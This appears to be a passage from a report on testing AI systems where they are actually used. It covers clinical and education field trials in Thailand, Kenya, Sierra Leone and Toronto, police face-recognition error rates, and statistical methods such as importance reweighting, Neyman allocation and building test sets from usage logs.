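For a study published in 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics that used the eye-screening software. The software rejected 21% of 1,838 photographs as too poor to read. Its designers had made it strict to avoid wrong readings, but most of the clinics had no room that nurses could darken to take good pictures. Patients with rejected photographs had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Some nurses discouraged patients from taking part because the patients might have to make that trip.

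Accuracy figures often leave out rejected cases. Suppose the software detects 91% of the disease in patients it can read but cannot read 21% of patients. If the clinic refers those patients to a hospital and half of them go, screening will find 0.79 × 91% + 0.21 × 50%, or about 82% of the disease. If none of them go, it will find 72%. Rejections may also be more common in some groups. Cataracts cloud the photograph, for example, so older patients may leave without a result more often, even if the software is equally accurate for every age group on the photographs it accepts.

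Poor internet connections caused further problems because the clinics had to upload each photograph. At one clinic, a two-hour outage cut the number of patients screened that day from 200 to 100. In Kenya, a tool for checking clinicians' decisions became slow when many clinicians used it at once. Its developers had missed this in testing and discovered it only by watching clinicians at work.

### Advice that clinicians only partly followed

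Penda Health uses the Kenyan tool, AI Consult, in its private clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, see most of the patients. As an officer types notes into the electronic record, OpenAI's GPT-4o checks them and returns a green, yellow or red signal. The officer must acknowledge a red alert but doesn't have to follow the advice. The model's instructions include Kenyan treatment guidelines, and Penda adjusted the instructions so that the tool would not recommend tests the clinics don't have.

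Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics, where a random half of the clinicians had access to an AI decision-support tool. Doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. The study estimates that the tool prevented one diagnostic error in about every 18 visits and one treatment error in about every 14. Together, these figures imply that clinicians without the tool made diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits and treatment errors in about 55%, and that most of these errors remained among clinicians with the tool.

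Ratings of notes are an imperfect measure of care. The tool prompts clinicians to write down more, which can improve a rating even if the patient gets the same treatment. OpenAI also funded the study, selected the doctors who rated the notes and took part in the analysis. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Fewer than four in ten patients answered the calls.

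*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of patients' outcomes, funded by the Gates Foundation. The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit for unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. Six Kenyan family doctors judged the cases without knowing which patients' clinicians had the tool.

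Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group. The 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups of patients came from different clinics. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group and 9% of the control group, while another, Pipeline, supplied 2% and 13%. Here is an invented example with two clinics:

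| Clinic | Share of control patients | Share of AI patients | Failures without tool | Failures with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| B | 20% | 40% | 4.0% | 3.2% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 1.6% | 1.8% |

The tool cuts the failure rate by a fifth at each clinic, but the overall rate is higher with the tool because a larger share of the patients it is used on attend clinic B, where failures are more common. Differences in patient mix also make a tool's average result in testing differ from its average in use.

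The trial was large enough to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a small benefit. Its best estimate was 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, and the results were compatible with anything from 13 fewer to 1 more. Agweyu and colleagues report that detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. A rare but important success would barely affect the average. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and said that without the tool she would have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect.

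The trial also examined how clinicians responded to the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and to some degree unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in 28% of cases. A test of the model's advice alone would therefore greatly overstate its effect on care.

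Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes and recorded more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. But the trial showed no clear improvement in several specific decisions. Among patients with a fever, for instance, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group received correct antibiotic treatment, including no antibiotic where none was needed. The tool cost about 4 US cents per patient, less than the 15 cents it appeared to save on antibiotics, so even a small medical benefit could make it worthwhile.

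The trial might have underestimated what the tool can do, for two reasons. It began four days after the earlier study ended, in largely the same clinics, so some clinicians in its control group may already have learned from the tool. During the earlier study, the share of AI-group visits that first produced a red alert had fallen from 45% to 35%. GPT-4o is also an old model now, and a newer one might give better advice, though that won't help much if clinicians respond to it in the same way.

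### An average gain that widens a gap

A system can also help a disadvantaged population while helping its weakest members least. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a trial of an AI maths tutor in 12 schools in Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce. Researchers randomly assigned half of 48 classrooms to use the tutor in two of their four weekly maths lessons for eight weeks. Pupils worked in pairs on a shared device, and their teachers introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards. The other classrooms had ordinary lessons. The trial enrolled 1,763 pupils aged 13 or older, of whom 1,423 took tests both before and after the trial.

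Scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations more in the classrooms with the tutor, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. The 95% interval ran from 0.03 to 0.49. Google and Fab AI equate the gain with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. That figure is large partly because typical progress there is slow, at around 0.15 to 0.2 standard deviations a year by their estimate.

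Pupils who started with higher scores gained more. In the researchers' statistical model, a pupil with a baseline score of zero, close to the average, gained 0.25 standard deviations. A pupil who started one standard deviation higher gained 0.45, and one who started one standard deviation lower gained only 0.06. The tutor therefore widened the gap between the stronger and weaker pupils by 0.39 standard deviations, although both gained.

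Weaker pupils could benefit less even if Gemini were equally accurate for everyone. For example, a pupil who doesn't yet understand division will learn less from an equally good explanation of fractions. Google and Fab AI suspect that motivation, digital skills and reading ability hold weaker pupils back. Their data give little support for the role of reading ability, because the benefit did not vary clearly with pupils' reading scores. But most pupils read poorly, so the trial could not show how strong readers would have done.

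The gain also came entirely from grade 8. In grade 7, pupils with the tutor scored 0.08 standard deviations lower than those without it. That comparison includes only 16 classrooms, and standard errors based on so few are often too small. Both grades took the same tests, so the older pupils probably started with higher scores. The difference between grades may therefore partly reflect the difference between stronger and weaker pupils.

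An outside company, Oxford MeasurEd, wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which pupils had used the tutor. This makes the result more credible than if Google had scored the tests. But no group had the devices and the pair work without the AI, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from Gemini.

A World Bank trial in Nigeria found a similar pattern. Martín De Simone and colleagues reported in 2025 that six weeks of tutoring with Microsoft's Copilot raised English scores by 0.23 standard deviations, with the largest gains among girls and among pupils already doing well. The average results in both countries are evidence that AI can help people on whom developers rarely test it, but a school that wants to help its weakest pupils would need to measure their gains separately.

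### Subgroups too small to judge

CHARTwatch, an early-warning system at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto, predicts which general medicine patients are likely to die or need intensive care. An alert triggers a set procedure for reassessing the patient. According to *Theoretical applications of artificial intelligence in smart infusion pump technology*, an earlier study at the hospital's network found that doctors' predictions of these outcomes were right less than a third of the time.

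Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) evaluated CHARTwatch by comparing general medicine patients before and after its introduction, without randomising them. They also looked at specialist wards that did not have it. The hospital's statement, *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (Unity Health Toronto, 2024), reports a 26% lower risk of unanticipated death. The study's lead author had led the system's development.

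CHARTwatch ran from late 2020 to mid-2022, during the pandemic, when much else in hospitals was changing. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that a before-and-after comparison can't separate a model's effect from such changes. Comparison with the specialist wards helps only if, without CHARTwatch, deaths would have changed in the same way in both groups of wards. The same review describes a stronger study, a randomised trial of another early-warning system, CONCERN, which reduced mortality by 35.6%.

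Michael Colacci and colleagues (2025) examined CHARTwatch's results by patients' age, sex and homelessness, and by their neighbourhood's material resources and share of racialised people and newcomers. The system detected similar proportions of deteriorating patients across these groups but raised more false alarms among the oldest patients. The death rate among patients not receiving palliative care fell from 2.1% to 1.6% overall, but the change was not statistically significant within any subgroup.

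This doesn't show whether every subgroup benefited equally, or whether any failed to benefit. A study needs about 11,400 admissions in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 2.1% to 1.6%. Verma and colleagues' evaluation had 13,649 general medicine admissions in total, according to *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review. Even a comparison of men and women would have had too few admissions, and homeless patients are a much smaller group.

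After the system was introduced, the share of homeless patients with new code status orders, which record whether staff should try to resuscitate a patient, rose from 2.7% to 27.5%. The share for other patients did not change significantly. Doctors may have been neglecting to ask homeless patients what they wanted until the alerts prompted them to. To judge whether the increase was an improvement, researchers would need to know what the orders said and whether patients had agreed to them.

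Such conversations could also affect the main result. If an alert leads a dying patient to choose palliative care, their death no longer counts as a non-palliative death, even though they may not have lived any longer. Total deaths are therefore a useful check. Colacci and colleagues found no significant change in total deaths within any subgroup, though these estimates were also imprecise.

The hospital did not have reliable data on race or language, so Colacci and colleagues classified patients by where they lived. A newcomer in a neighbourhood with few newcomers would have been counted in the wrong group, and such errors tend to hide differences between groups. Better records would not solve the problem of small numbers, however. *Validation of a proprietary deterioration index model* (Byrd, 2023), a retrospective test of a different deterioration model, found measures of bias 14% worse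 for American Indian and Alaska Native patients, but many combinations of age, race and sex contained few or no patients.

### Sites with unusual support

Most of these systems ran with more help than an ordinary clinic or school would have. In Sierra Leone, a field monitor at each school charged the devices and fixed technical problems. Penda had used electronic records since 2017 and had a strong programme for improving care. Even there, clinicians with AI Consult left only slightly fewer red alerts unresolved in the first month than the control group would have. Unresolved alerts fell substantially after Penda coached the clinicians, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool and showed each clinician how they ranked against others. The later trial added no such incentives, which may be one reason clinicians so often ignored good advice.

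Agweyu and colleagues suggest that AI Consult might do more good in places with lower standards of care, since Penda's were already high. An earlier set of automatic reminders, together with other improvements, had raised Penda clinicians' adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. But a rural public clinic may lack the reliable internet, prompt note-taking and coaching that the tool depends on. A trial at one private urban network can't show whether the greater need in such clinics would increase the benefit more than the weaker support would reduce it.

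In *When AI that Works in Delhi Fails in Sonipat*, Datta, a radiologist, describes software that a private hospital in Delhi developed to read chest X-rays. It was 95% accurate on its test data. The developers then installed it at a rural health centre that had an older X-ray machine and no radiologist, so nobody there could tell which reports were wrong. When the research team eventually checked them, the results were so bad that the team shut the project down. Datta names neither the hospital nor the product and gives no error rate for the rural centre, so this is an anecdote rather than a field study. It still shows why lacking a specialist is not enough to justify using an AI system. Staff who know they have no reading can send a patient they are worried about to hospital, but a false "normal" may lead them not to.

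Field studies may rarely record failures like this one, because a centre that can't check the software's reports can't easily take part in a study either. A trial could include such centres by bringing in outside specialists to check a sample of cases. It could also give a random selection of the sites the coaching and technical help that Penda's clinicians had, then compare them with the other sites to measure how much of the benefit depends on that support.

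## Reweighting test results to match the people a system is used on

A field trial takes months and covers one set of sites. A hospital or police force that already has error rates for each group can roughly estimate the overall rate for its own population in an afternoon, by weighting each group's rate by its share of that population. Survey researchers reweight responses in the same way when too few young people answer. The method only works under two conditions, which operators often can't check.

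### Deriving the weights

Call one kind of case x. Let p(x) be the share of test cases of that kind, q(x) its share of actual uses, and e(x) the system's error rate on it. The tester measures the sum of p(x) × e(x) over all kinds of case. The operator wants the sum of q(x) × e(x). Multiplying and dividing by p(x) changes nothing, so:

sum of q(x) × e(x) = sum of p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × e(x)

The right-hand side is again an average over the test cases, but each case is now weighted by q(x) / p(x), which is called importance weighting. A kind of case that is three times as common in use as in the test gets a weight of 3.

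If the test in the two-group example from the beginning had 1,000 cases, 900 came from group A, with 18 errors, and 100 came from group B, with 10 errors. The customer's cases are 40% A and 60% B, so each A case gets a weight of 40/90, or about 0.44, and each B case gets a weight of 60/10, or 6. The 18 errors in group A then count as 8 and the 10 in group B count as 60, for a total of 68 errors per 1,000 cases, which is the customer's 6.8% error rate.

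In post-stratification, x is the group. Every case in a group has the same weight, which is the group's exposure share divided by its test share. The test share cancels out when the weighted errors are averaged, leaving the deployment-weighted error. An operator can therefore calculate this error from the published group error rates and its own exposure shares, without individual test records.

The standard reference in machine learning is Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. Covariate shift occurs when the mix of cases changes but the relation between a case and its correct answer stays the same. Shimodaira used the weights to fit models, not to test them. *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift* (2026) reports that he showed q(x) / p(x) is the best weight when there is enough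 data. It also notes that a correctly specified model may not need weights in training, but an unbiased estimate of its error in a new population generally requires them.

If x includes age, lighting, camera and time of day, there are too many combinations to count the cases in each, so analysts often train a second model to tell test cases from live ones. If it is trained on equal numbers of each, a test case that it gives a 75% probability of being live gets a weight of 3 (0.75 divided by 0.25).

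Sometimes an operator publishes only totals, such as the share of searches for women and the share for each ethnic group, but not the share for Black women. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) gives a method for this case that weights the test data to match the published totals and allows for uncertainty in those totals.

### Two conditions

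Reweighting works only if the test includes every group on which operators use the system. If a group is missing, its share of the test, p(x), is zero and there are no results to weight. The National Physical Laboratory's test of the Police National Database software gives rates for Asian, Black and White people, who make up 95% of the population of England and Wales according to census figures. Assuming half of each group are women, census weights give those three groups an average false positive identification rate of 0.67% at a threshold of 0.8. The rate for the other 5% could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the rate for the whole population is between 0.63% and 5.6%. The extremes are unlikely, but an analyst who leaves out the 5% assumes that their rate is close to the average for the rest.

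The system must also make errors at the same rate within each group in both settings. Covariate shift alone doesn't guarantee this, because the mix of people within a group may change too. A tuberculosis programme that weights its test results only by age will get the wrong answer if scarred lungs are more common among its older patients than among the older people in the test. Weighting by past disease as well would fix that, but the more finely the test is divided, the more likely it is that some groups will be empty.

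*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how the second condition can fail without anyone noticing. A model predicts which subscribers will leave a music streaming service, partly from how much they listen. Recorded listening may drop because people are listening less, or because the software that matches listening records to accounts has failed, so the model receives a zero for someone who listened all week. The recorded data can look the same in both cases.

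An invented test of 200 subscribers illustrates what weighting does here. Twenty have stopped listening, and 16 of them leave. The other 180 still listen, and 18 of them leave. The model flags everyone with no recorded listening. Its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, is twice the number of correct flags divided by the sum of all flags and all people who leave. The matching software then fails for a random half of subscribers, which wipes the records of 90 active listeners.

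| | Flagged | Correctly flagged | Actually leave | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 20 | 16 | 34 | 0.59 |
| After the failure | 110 | 25 | 34 | 0.35 |
| Estimate from weighting | 110 | 88 | 97 | 0.85 |

Weighting counts the 90 active listeners as people who have stopped listening, most of whom leave. The weighted results therefore show a large improvement, although the model has become much worse.

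In Leest and colleagues' experiment with real subscriber data, weighting gave a very accurate estimate of the F1 score when the population changed. Its average error was 0.01, compared with 0.12 when assuming no change. When the researchers instead set the activity of a random half of subscribers to zero, weighting was less accurate than assuming no change, with an error of 0.16 compared with 0.09. Weighting was also less accurate when both changes happened at once, with an error of 0.11 compared with 0.06.

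Their remedy is to copy the fault onto the old test data, then compute weights only from variables that the fault has not affected. On the subscriber data, this reduced the average error in the F1 estimate from 0.10–0.17, depending on the kind of fault, to 0.07–0.08. But for loan defaults with missing data, assuming no change gave the best F1 estimate. The researchers also created the faults themselves, so they knew which ones to copy. In a twelve-week demonstration, their method failed to detect a sharp fall in accuracy in week 8, when the share of subscribers leaving nearly doubled for reasons the researchers could not establish.

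### The police database with arrest weights

The National Physical Laboratory's test results can show the effect of reweighting. At a threshold of 0.8, the average false positive rate among its volunteers was 2.7%. The laboratory also lists the 530,481 arrests it used as a stand-in for police searches. The table combines these arrest figures with the test results.

| Group | Share of arrests | False positive rate | Contribution to average, in points | Share of false positives |
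|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 0.7% | 3.0% | 0.020 | 4% |
| Asian men | 7.2% | 5.3% | 0.383 | 70% |
| Black women | 1.0% | 9.9% | 0.100 | 18% |
| Black men | 8.6% | 0.4% | 0.034 | 6% |
| White women | 13.3% | 0.1% | 0.013 | 2% |
| White men | 69.2% | 0.0% | 0.000 | 0% |
| All | 100% | | 0.55 | 100% |

Reweighting by share of arrests lowers the average false positive rate from 2.7% to 0.55%, because 69% of the weight goes to White men, who had no measurable false positives. Black women made up 16% of the volunteers in these six groups and contributed more than half of the original average. They account for 1% of arrests, so they now contribute only 0.1 percentage points. The rate for Black women remains 9.9%, since weighting changes only how much each group counts. A police force that published only the 0.55% average would understate the rate for Black women by a factor of 18.

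The group with the most arrests has the lowest false positive rate, which goes against the hypothesis that the system is used most on the groups for which it is least accurate. But Asian men and Black women, who together make up 8% of arrests, account for 88% of the false positives.

At a threshold of 0.7, the same arithmetic gives average false positive rates of 35% with equal numbers from each group, 16% with census weights and 14% with arrest weights. Each is about a percentage point above the laboratory's own figure, perhaps because the laboratory averaged over people and pictures slightly differently. White men have a false positive rate of 8.4% at that threshold, so giving them more weight lowers the average much less than it does at 0.8.

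The lower threshold may be closer to the one police use. The forces' setting is secret, but the Home Office says that at that setting the software returns the right person in over 99% of searches for people who are in the database. In the laboratory's test, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.8 or lower.

### What arrests leave out

The demographic mix of searches may differ from that of arrests, because officers run a face search when they have a picture of an unknown suspect, which is more likely after a shop theft than after a fraud. The phone scans in South Wales are a different kind of search, but they give an idea of how large the difference could be. In the figures that Bot Mutiny reports, ethnic minority people's share of those scans was about 2.2 times their share of arrests. If the same ratio held for Asian and Black people's share of database searches,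 that share would be 38% instead of 17.5%, and the average false positive rate would be 1.2% instead of 0.55%. Searches for people who are not in the database, which are the ones that matter here, may have a different mix again.

The second condition is doubtful too. The laboratory searched a database with equal numbers from each group, and it notes that the mix of groups in a database can affect differences in false positive rates. The database that police search has about 19 million custody pictures, according to the Home Office. If it has the same mix as the arrests, it holds about 6 times as many pictures of Black women as the test database did, and more than 400 times as many of White men. The false positive rate for White men, which was zero in the test, would probably be higher with that many pictures. Because White men have 69% of the weight, even a rate of 1% for them would more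 than double the average. The pictures that police search with, from security cameras, doorbells and phones, are also lower quality than the laboratory's.

The table groups false positives by the person in the probe image, but the person harmed is the one whose stored picture comes up, and that person often belongs to another group. At a threshold of 0.7 with arrest weights, searches for White men produce about 42% of the false positives, but the laboratory found that White men make up 29% of the people wrongly ranked first. For Asian men the shares are about 20% and 27%, and for Black women about 5% and 9%. So at least one in eight false positives comes from a search for a White man that brings up someone who is not a White man. The laboratory gives no such breakdown at 0.8.

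The paper concluded from its tables that the mix of probe images can have a larger effect than the software's bias on who comes up in a search. When each group supplied the same number of probes, Black women's share of the people wrongly ranked first at a threshold of 0.7 was four times their share when the probes were weighted to match arrests. But reweighting can't reduce the ratio between two groups' error rates, and an innocent person's chance of a false match in a given search depends on those rates, regardless of the average across groups.

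### Weights cost precision

A weighted average relies heavily on a few cases. The survey statistician Leslie Kish proposed a simple way to express the loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

If every weight is the same, the effective sample size equals the number of cases. In the two-group example, the weights add up to 1,000 and their squares to 3,778, so the 1,000 cases are equivalent to about 265 equally weighted ones. Most of this reduction comes from counting 100 people from group B six times each.

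*Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) notes that full weighting can be unstable in small samples, and that overlap between the two populations affects how well it works. Leest and colleagues cap every weight at 5. Another approach, common when fitting models, is to raise each weight to a power between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). The table shows what these adjustments do in the two-group example, where the true answer is 6.8%.

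| Weights | Estimated error rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 1,000 |
| Square root of the full weights | 4.3% | 714 |
| Full weights, capped at 5 | 6.4% | 302 |
| Full weights | 6.8% | 265 |

Capping the weights can be worthwhile when a few cases have very large ones. Taking the square root of the weights would be a poor choice here, because it would give a more precise estimate of performance on a population other than the one the system is used on.

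By Kish's formula, arrest weights reduce the 377 volunteers in the police test's six groups to an effective sample size of 165. But the formula assumes that results vary equally in every group, and in this test some groups' results vary much more than others'. The standard error of the 0.55% national average therefore has to come from the groups' own standard errors, by multiplying each by the group's share of arrests, squaring the results, adding them up and taking the square root. That gives 0.16 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 0.9%. The 45 Asian men account for 94% of the estimated variance.

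Even that interval is too narrow. The laboratory found no false positives among the 86 White men it tested, so their rate has a standard error of zero in the calculation, as if it were known exactly. If the true rate were 0.2%, which a test of that size could easily miss, the average would be 0.69%.

### Dividing a testing budget

A tester who knows the exposure shares in advance can choose how many people to test from each group. The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out in 1934 how to get the most precise overall average from a fixed number of cases:

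number from a group ∝ exposure share × standard deviation of its results

When each result is either right or wrong, a group's standard deviation is the square root of e × (1 − e), where e is the group's error rate. In the two-group example, this is 0.14 for group A, which has a 2% error rate, and 0.30 for group B, which has a 10% error rate. With 40% of use in group A and 60% in group B, the tester should take 76% of cases from group B. That lowers the standard error of the 6.8% weighted error rate from 1.8 percentage points with the original test to 0.75. Testing the groups in proportion to use would do nearly as well, at 0.79.

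Proportional testing does badly in the police example. The next table divides the laboratory's 377 volunteers among the groups in three ways. The variation within each group is calculated from the laboratory's rounded standard errors. Neyman's formula would include no White men, because their results did not vary, so the table uses the variation in White women's results for them.

| Group | Tested by the laboratory | In proportion to arrests | Neyman allocation |
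|---|---|---|---|
| Asian women | 53 | 3 | 7 |
| Asian men | 45 | 27 | 179 |
| Black women | 60 | 4 | 34 |
| Black men | 51 | 32 | 31 |
| White women | 82 | 50 | 20 |
| White men | 86 | 261 | 105 |
| Standard error of the average, in points | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

A test that sampled people in proportion to arrests would include 261 White men, who produce hardly any false positives, and only 4 Black women. It would estimate the average less precisely than the laboratory's roughly balanced test did. Neyman's allocation cuts the standard error by a third, mostly by testing four times as many Asian men.

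Neyman's allocation gives the most precise estimate of the average error rate, but it can make the estimates for individual groups less precise. It reduces the number of Black women from 60 to 34, which raises the standard error of their error rate from 2.6 to about 3.5 points, although their error rate is the highest. Reducing the standard error to 1.3 points, half of what it was with 60, would take about 240 Black women. A sensible compromise is to set a minimum for every group, large enough to measure its own error rate, and to divide the rest of the budget by Neyman's formula. The minimum depends on how small an error rate the test must be able to rule out, which depends on the standard the system has to meet.

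If cases cost more to test in some groups than in others, the tester divides each group's number in the formula by the square root of its cost per case. A group whose cases cost four times as much then gets half as many as it otherwise would. The formula also needs error rates, which the tester doesn't yet have. The tester can estimate them with a small pilot, but if some group has no errors in the pilot, the problem that arose with White men will recur.

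### Borrowing strength for small groups

Dividing the police test by ethnicity, sex and the laboratory's four age bands would produce 24 groups with an average of about 16 volunteers each. Hardly any of their error rates would mean much on their own. Multilevel regression estimates them together. It predicts each group's rate from its characteristics, then combines the prediction with the group's own result. In the simplest version:

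estimate = k × group's own rate + (1 − k) × predicted rate

Here k, the weight on a group's measured rate, is the variance of true rates between groups divided by the sum of that variance and the group's squared standard error. Suppose a group has 3 errors in 30 cases, a measured rate of 10%. Similar groups average 4%, which serves as the prediction, and true rates typically differ from the prediction by 3 points. The group's standard error is 5.5 points, so k is 9 / (9 + 30), or 0.23, and the estimate is 5.4%. With 300 errors in 3,000 cases, k would be 0.97 and the estimate 9.8%. Analysts can then post-stratify, weighting each group's estimate by its exposure share. Pollsters combine these two steps to estimate opinion in small areas from national surveys.

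Estimating each group's error rate partly from other groups' data makes the estimates more accurate on average, but it pulls unusual rates towards the others, including the unusually high rates that testers of small groups are looking for. In the police test, a model that added one effect for ethnicity and another for sex would predict 6.4% for Black women and 2.9% for Asian men. Their measured rates are 9.9% and 5.3%. A better model would let the effect of sex differ between ethnic groups, but with few people in each group it would still shrink those differences. Testers should therefore publish the raw counts next to the modelled rates.

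Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a different source of extra information. Expert labels are expensive, but an automatic grader can mark thousands of cases cheaply. The method takes the grader's average over all the cases and corrects it with a smaller random sample that experts have also marked:

estimate = grader's error rate on all cases + (experts' rate − grader's rate) on the shared sample

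For example, an automatic grader might find errors in 12% of 10,000 chatbot answers in Yoruba. Doctors who speak Yoruba mark a random 200 of them and find errors in 34, while the grader finds errors in 22 of the same 200. The doctors' error rate is 6 percentage points higher than the grader's, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 answers is 18%. If the doctors and the grader disagree on 16 answers, the standard error is 2.0 points, compared with 2.7 points using the doctors' marks alone. Without the grader, the doctors would have had to mark about 360 answers to reach the same standard error.

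The gain depends on how closely the grader agrees with the experts. A grader that is poor at Yoruba adds little, so the method may help least in the languages where experts are hardest to find. The correction must also come from the group in question. If the company used the correction for English, where the grader might need none, it would report 12% and miss a third of the errors.

### Benchmark scores for particular uses

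Gans, whose model of uneven performance supplied the bridge with long and short spans, proposes the same reweighting for language model benchmarks. Many of these average a model's scores over subjects or tasks, so a subject that users rarely ask about may count as much as one they ask about constantly. His replacement is:

deployment score = sum over subjects of share of use × score

The share of requests in each subject would come from usage logs or other data on what people ask. A single average can't suit every use. In an invented example, model P scores 95% on coding and 70% on law, while model Q scores 85% and 82%. Q has the higher simple average, 83.5% to 82.5%. In a coding assistant where 90% of requests are about code, P leads by 92.5% to 84.7%. In a legal service with the opposite mix, Q leads by 82.3% to 72.5%. Gans suggests that evaluators publish scores for a few typical settings,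 such as consumer chat, office work and coding. He also wants them to report how much scores vary between subjects, and to keep tests of rare but serious failures separate.

Such scores would change what developers have reason to improve. A builder with one spare support for the bridge can put it in the middle of either the 8-metre or the 2-metre span. Either way, the simple average span falls from 5 metres to 3.3. The average weighted by distance walked falls from 6.8 metres to 3.6 if the support goes under the long span, but only to 6.6 if it goes under the short one.

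When nobody has usage data, Gans recommends reporting the coefficient of variation of the error rates, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. In his model, the error that users experience is the benchmark's error multiplied by 1 plus the square of the coefficient of variation of the spans. This factor is 2 when the supports are placed randomly, and it relies on weak areas being larger and so attracting more use. In the police test, the false positive rates of the six groups have a coefficient of 1.15. Applying the formula mechanically would raise their simple average from 3.1% to 7.2%, but weighting by arrests lowers it to 0.55%. This example supports Gans's presentation of the coefficient for benchmark scores as a diagnostic, not an estimate. A wide spread is a sign that reweighting could matter a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the error rate would rise or fall.

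Gans suggests starting with existing usage data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own prompts and vote on the answers, to set the weights, though its users may differ from a company's customers. He also suggests giving more weight to subjects where errors are more serious. How people use a system also depends on its accuracy. If a chatbot declines the questions it is likely to get wrong, or users learn not to ask them, the log will contain mostly easy questions and the deployment score will rise. Gans therefore wants evaluators to publish both the value people get from the system and the share of tasks on which they rely on it.

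## Drawing test cases from actual use

Reweighting can't produce results for a kind of case that the test left out. An operator who needs such cases can take them from records of the system's use.

### From log to test set

Suppose a company runs a chatbot that answers medical questions. Of its conversations, 95% are in English, 4% in Hindi and 1% in Yoruba. It could build a test in seven steps:

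1. The company logs a random share of all conversations, including those that users abandon.
2. Software removes names, addresses and other personal details, and staff check a sample of the results.
3. A classifier sorts the conversations into strata, in this case by language.
4. The company draws conversations at random within each stratum, taking a larger fraction from the small ones.
5. Doctors who speak the language write down what a correct answer must contain, without seeing the chatbot's reply.
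6. The company runs the current model on the same questions and scores its answers against the doctors' notes.
7. A few months later, the company repeats the process with new conversations.

A simple random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 10 in Yoruba. The company could instead draw 400 in English and 300 in each of the other languages, then weight the results by each language's share of actual use.

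Removing personal details can damage the test. The right dose of a drug may depend on the patient's age, and a question about the nearest clinic can't be answered without a location. Replacing these details with similar invented ones preserves more of the question than deleting them.

### Matching a test to real coding requests

In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to coding agents, AI systems that edit a user's files and run commands. They sampled about 20,000 sessions from June and July 2026, roughly the same number from each day, all from users who had consented to research use. A language model identified 14,603 of these as involving code and labelled them on six axes: broad and detailed task type, usage scenario, broad and detailed technical domain, and the user's role.

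An algorithm then chose 300 candidates with nearly the same mix of labels. It first set a target for each label. For example, 68% of the coding sessions came from software developers, so the target was 204 developers. It then scored each remaining session by adding up the unfilled fractions of the targets for its six labels. It selected the session with the highest score, updated the counts and repeated this until it had 300.

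Shi and colleagues measured the match with total variation distance:

distance = ½ × sum over categories of |share in test − share in use|

The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no category in common. In the two-group example from the beginning, each group's share differs by 50 percentage points, so the distance is ½ × (50% + 50%), or 0.5. If each category's error rate is the same in both sets, the average error rates of the two sets differ by at most this distance times the gap between the highest and lowest category error rates.

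The table compares the candidates with 1,531 tasks from three versions of SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark in which agents fix reported problems in existing software projects.

| Axis | SWE-bench's distance from real use | The 300 candidates' distance |
|---|---|---|
| Task type, broad | 0.72 | 0.012 |
| Task type, detailed | 0.79 | 0.019 |
| Usage scenario | 0.57 | 0.022 |
| Technical domain, broad | 0.23 | 0.007 |
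| Technical domain, detailed | 0.53 | 0.023 |
| User's role | 0.25 | 0.006 |

Bug fixing accounts for 67% of the SWE-bench tasks but only 14% of the coding sessions with a task-type label. An agent that is good at fixing bugs and poor at other work would therefore look better on SWE-bench than it does to its users.

The distances for task type are somewhat inflated, because only 7,590 of the 14,603 coding sessions have a task-type label and the calculation treats "no label" as a separate category. Programming makes up 53% of the labelled sessions and all of SWE-bench, so without the unlabelled sessions the distance on the broad axis would be about 0.47 instead of 0.72, which is still far more than the candidates' distance.

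A close match on each axis doesn't guarantee the right combinations. If half of all requests come from students and half concern websites, a test could match both shares without including a single student asking about a website. Rare requests can also disappear, because a category that makes up 0.1% of use has a target of 0.3 sessions, which will usually round down to zero. None of the six axes covers the user's language or country.

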